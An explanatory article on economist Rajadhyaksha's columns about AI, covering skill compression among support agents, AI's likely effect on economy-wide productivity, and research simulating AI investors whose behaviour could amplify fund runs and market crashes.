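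As late as November 2025, the Sixteenth Finance Commission's website had a page that wrongly called Rajadhyaksha a full-time member and repeated his Artha Global biography. The commission's *Composition* correctly lists Panda and omits him, so the commission's recommendations should not be attributed to Rajadhyaksha.

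## What has he argued about AI, productivity and work?

Rajadhyaksha has written at least three Mint columns about AI. In one, he asks what happens to expertise when a tool makes everybody better at a job. In another, he asks whether AI will raise growth across a whole economy. The most recent is about what algorithms could do to financial markets. He has written many more columns on inflation, budgets and the states.

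Only the column on expertise has a firm date, 5 February 2025. The growth column is undated on Artha Global's website. It may be older because it has a lower serial number there, but this is weak evidence, since the site has sometimes added old articles late. The financial markets column probably dates from the middle of 2026, because the research it seems to discuss came out on 21 May that year. Artha Global also lists an April 2025 article on what India's national AI programme could learn from France, but names no author, so it may not be his.

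He told The Seen and the Unseen in 2024 that he does not choose a topic such as AI and then read up on it. His columns on expertise and on markets fit that description, since each discusses research that an economist might have come across anyway. His interest in AI may be connected to his older worry about jobs, though this is an inference.

### If everyone is an expert

*AI tools raise productivity and can also act as great equalizers* (2025) opens with a company that gives its customer-support staff a generative AI assistant. The example comes from a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who measured how many complaints each of 5,179 support agents resolved in an hour. Rajadhyaksha explains that the agents spent less time on each query, handled more chats an hour and solved a larger share of the problems. Customers were happier, and fewer agents quit,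 because they had fewer angry people to deal with.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. In the 2023 version of their paper, output rose by 14% on average and by 34% among new and less skilled agents, while the most experienced gained very little. Rajadhyaksha thought this difference was the most interesting result.

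Economists call the narrowing of such a gap skill compression. Suppose a novice completes 10 units of work an hour and an expert 20, and a new tool raises their output to 13.5 and 21. The expert used to produce twice as much as the novice and now produces about 1.6 times as much. A team of five novices and five experts goes from 150 units an hour to 172.5, a rise of 15%, and the novices produce 17.5 of the extra 22.5 units.

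Novices gain more than experts, who already know most of what the assistant suggests. Its suggestions are based on what worked in earlier conversations, so it passes on the best agents' habits to people who have not yet learned them.

Rajadhyaksha then asks whether anyone is still an expert if everyone becomes one. That depends on what "expert" means. If an expert is someone who can do the job well, the tool produces more experts and nobody has to lose. But experts are also paid for being scarce. A company that paid its best agent double because she did twice the work has a reason to pay her less once she does only 1.6 times as much as others, even though her own output has risen slightly.

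That could eventually make the tool less useful too. If experience pays less, fewer people will spend years acquiring it, and the assistant will have fewer good conversations to draw on when the company launches a new product. Companies could avoid this by paying their best agents for the knowledge they supply, but they have little reason to do so while the old conversations are still useful.

A more basic worry is that the novices have no expertise and are only reading from a screen. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond have some evidence against this. When the software broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had evidently learned something. But the study covered only one company and one fairly repetitive job, in which agents soon find out whether an answer worked.

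In its summary of the column, Artha Global goes further and says AI can close skill gaps in society as well as inside organisations. The support study cannot show that, because an assistant that helps new call-centre workers catch up with experienced ones does nothing for farm labourers. If it raises call-centre pay, it widens the gap between call-centre workers and farm labourers. In India, where so many people still work on farms, that gap is larger than the one between new and experienced call-centre workers.

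Equal output does not guarantee equal incomes either. If the number of customer complaints does not rise, a team that becomes 15% more productive can do the same work with 13% fewer people. The novices who keep their jobs catch up with the experts, but others are never hired.

### "Still an if"

Rajadhyaksha is more cautious in his column on growth. In an extract on Artha Global's website, he describes an economy-wide productivity gain as "still an if". He adds that even if it comes, it may have "important distributional effects", meaning that some people's incomes could fall while the total rises.

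A big productivity gain on one task can become a small one for a whole country. To illustrate with numbers that are not his, suppose AI raises productivity by 30% on tasks that make up 10% of firms' costs, and half of all firms use it. The gain for the economy is 30% of 10%, halved, or 1.5%. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.15% a year, which would be almost impossible to spot in an economy that has been growing at more than 6%. The result depends heavily on how much work AI can do. If it handled tasks worth 40% of costs at every firm, the same 30% gain would add 12%.

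Gains can also shrink inside a single firm, because AI speeds up some steps of a job and not others. Suppose a software release takes 100 hours of work, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the 40 hours become 10 and the total falls to 70, so the team can put out only about 43% more releases in the same time. Even if coding took no time, each release would still take 60 hours.

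In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that AI had brought the paradox back. They considered several explanations, including that the hopes for AI were false, but favoured the view that the gains were delayed, because a firm has to reorganise its work around a new technology before it gains much. In the meantime, it spends money and staff time on changes that do not yet produce anything to sell.

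If they are right, weak statistics today are poor evidence about the next decade. But this explanation can be used to excuse almost any disappointment for a while. It is more convincing when there are signs of reorganisation, such as firms redesigning jobs or retraining staff, than when the only evidence is that people have bought the technology.

AI's effect on growth also depends heavily on what kind of technology it turns out to be. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point out that some innovations raise growth only while they are spreading. In the 1.5% example, the gain would double by the time every firm had adopted AI, then stop growing. Other innovations have much longer-lasting effects, because people keep finding new uses for them or they make it easier to invent things. If AI raised a country's growth from 2% to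 2.5% a year by speeding up research, output after thirty years would be about 16% higher than without it. In the spring of 2026, Baily and colleagues still considered the effect on labour productivity uncertain.

India's experience with computers is fairly encouraging. In *New Digital Economy and the Paradox of Productivity*, an article in the Reserve Bank's bulletin, Chattopadhyay, Sengupta and Joshi (2024) tested the Solow paradox on Indian data. They estimated that information and communication technology accounted for 5% of output growth between 1981 and 1990, and 13.2% between 1992 and 2023. If output grew by 6.4% a year, the later share would be a little over 0.8 percentage points of that growth.

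However, part of that increase could come from the size of India's software industry. An industry that sells services to foreign companies can add a lot to growth without making Indian shops or farms more productive. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did find that the technology sector had better productivity, on average, than the rest of the economy. But if AI follows the same course, the benefits may go mainly to the sector that already has the best-paid workers.

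### Who gains, and who gets hired

According to Artha Global, Rajadhyaksha's column on growth is partly about the difficulties AI creates for countries with large labour markets. Even a modest change in total income can hide large gains and losses. If national income rises from 100 to 101.5 while the combined income of workers in the jobs most exposed to AI falls from 10 to 8, everyone else gains 3.5. That is enough to compensate the losers in full, but only if the government can collect the money and find the people who need it, which is harder in India than in a country where most workers have a payslip.

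If AI helps beginners most, as the support study found, companies should want more of them. In the example above, a beginner used to produce half as much as an expert and now produces 64% as much, so if wages haven't changed, beginners are better value relative to experts than before. But the study measured people who already had jobs, so it cannot show how many beginners companies would hire.

In November 2025 Mint reported that automation was changing technology hiring in India, and that global capability centres, the offices foreign companies run there for their own technology and back-office work, were cutting back on routine recruitment. The slowdown was adding to the troubles of the big staffing firms, though one of them, Quess, increased its revenue by 5% over the previous quarter.

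The evidence on expertise also comes mostly from tools that assist a worker, but companies are increasingly using agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision. This matters for Rajadhyaksha's argument because a novice with an assistant still handles routine complaints. If an agent handles those by itself, people are left with the difficult ones, where experience counts most. Skill compression could then reverse, with experts becoming more valuable and beginners having fewer easy cases to learn from.

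Agents could also make the economy-wide gain more likely. If they sped up the coding in the software example and also halved the 60 hours of planning, reviewing and testing, a release would take 40 hours and the team could put out two and a half times as many as before. But this would also remove far more of the work that people do. As agents improve, the condition Rajadhyaksha introduces with "if" looks more likely to be met, and his point about distribution looks stronger.

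This would also relate to his older concern that India may have too few buyers. If AI moves income from people who spend most of their wages to shareholders who save much of their profits, firms could produce more but find it harder to sell what they make. That link is again an inference, and it is weaker for companies that sell abroad.

### Black Monday and the algorithms

The column on markets is closer to his usual subjects. Its title refers to Black Monday, 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. Scientific American's *ChatGPT on Wall Street Could Be Disastrous, Financial History Shows* partly attributes the crash to program trading, which big investors had taken up earlier in the decade. To limit their losses, many used programs that sold automatically as prices fell. The selling pushed prices lower, which set off more selling.

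The title of Rajadhyaksha's column describes the possible effects of AI algorithms as "much harder to fathom". This is plausible, because an algorithm that learns from experience works out its own rule, whereas a person wrote the selling rules of 1987 and could have stated them.

According to Artha Global's *Media* page, the column discusses new research from the European Central Bank on how AI agents could amplify panic and disrupt coordination. The research is almost certainly *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026). The bank published the paper, but only one of its four authors works there, and they were not speaking for the bank.

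Anand and colleagues simulated an investment fund with AI systems as its investors. Each independently decided whether to stay invested or redeem its shares, which means selling them back to the fund for cash. Redeeming gave a small but certain return, while staying could pay more but paid nothing if the fund failed.

An investor's best choice depends on the fund's underlying health, which the researchers varied. A very weak fund fails whatever its investors do. A very strong one survives even if they all leave, so nobody should leave. A fund in between survives if investors stay and fails if they rush out. Either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor should do what they expect the others to do. Bank runs work in the same way.

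The researchers compared two kinds of AI. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, estimates what each action is worth and adjusts the estimate after every result. Large language models received a description of the situation and reasoned about it. The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even from funds strong enough to survive. The language models never redeemed from strong funds, but were unpredictable in the middle range.

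Q-learning goes wrong because of something psychologists and economists call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves as well. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 if the fund survives and 0 if it fails. The algorithm currently values staying at 1.5, and each result moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards what it has just received. One failure lowers the estimate to 1.2, and another lowers it to 0.96. Redeeming now has the higher value, so the algorithm redeems and seldom collects the good results that would correct its mistake. If the fund fails only one time in ten, staying is really worth 1.8. (The numbers are an illustration, simpler than the experiment.)

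The investors in Anand and colleagues' simulation all ended up worse off. This differs from the better-known worry that pricing algorithms will learn to collude, which would benefit the sellers using them at customers' expense.

The language models did not learn from repeated payoffs, so earlier failures could not discourage them. They had difficulty in the middle range because economic theory gives no single right answer there. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do and acted on them. The researchers found this by using another language model to classify the investors' written reasoning, though a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached its decision.

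When the researchers gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's health, their predictions became more alike and the models tended to take the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

More agreement among AI agents can be harmful. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could cause a market meltdown by all reacting to the same signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In the experiment, each investor had slightly different private information. If thousands of real agents relied on the same news feed, they could all sensibly decide to sell at once when the news was bad.

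The experiment is a better guide to how a run might start than to how likely one is. Anand and colleagues cite a figure that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60% to 70% of US share trading by volume, but few of these resemble a bare Q-learning program with nobody watching its losses. Real agents may also combine the two designs, using a language model that reasons about the news and learns from a record of past trades. Such an agent could also develop the hot stove problem.

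The remedies Anand and colleagues suggest include circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too fast. They do not require a regulator to know what kind of software is selling, or why. American exchanges introduced them after Black Monday.
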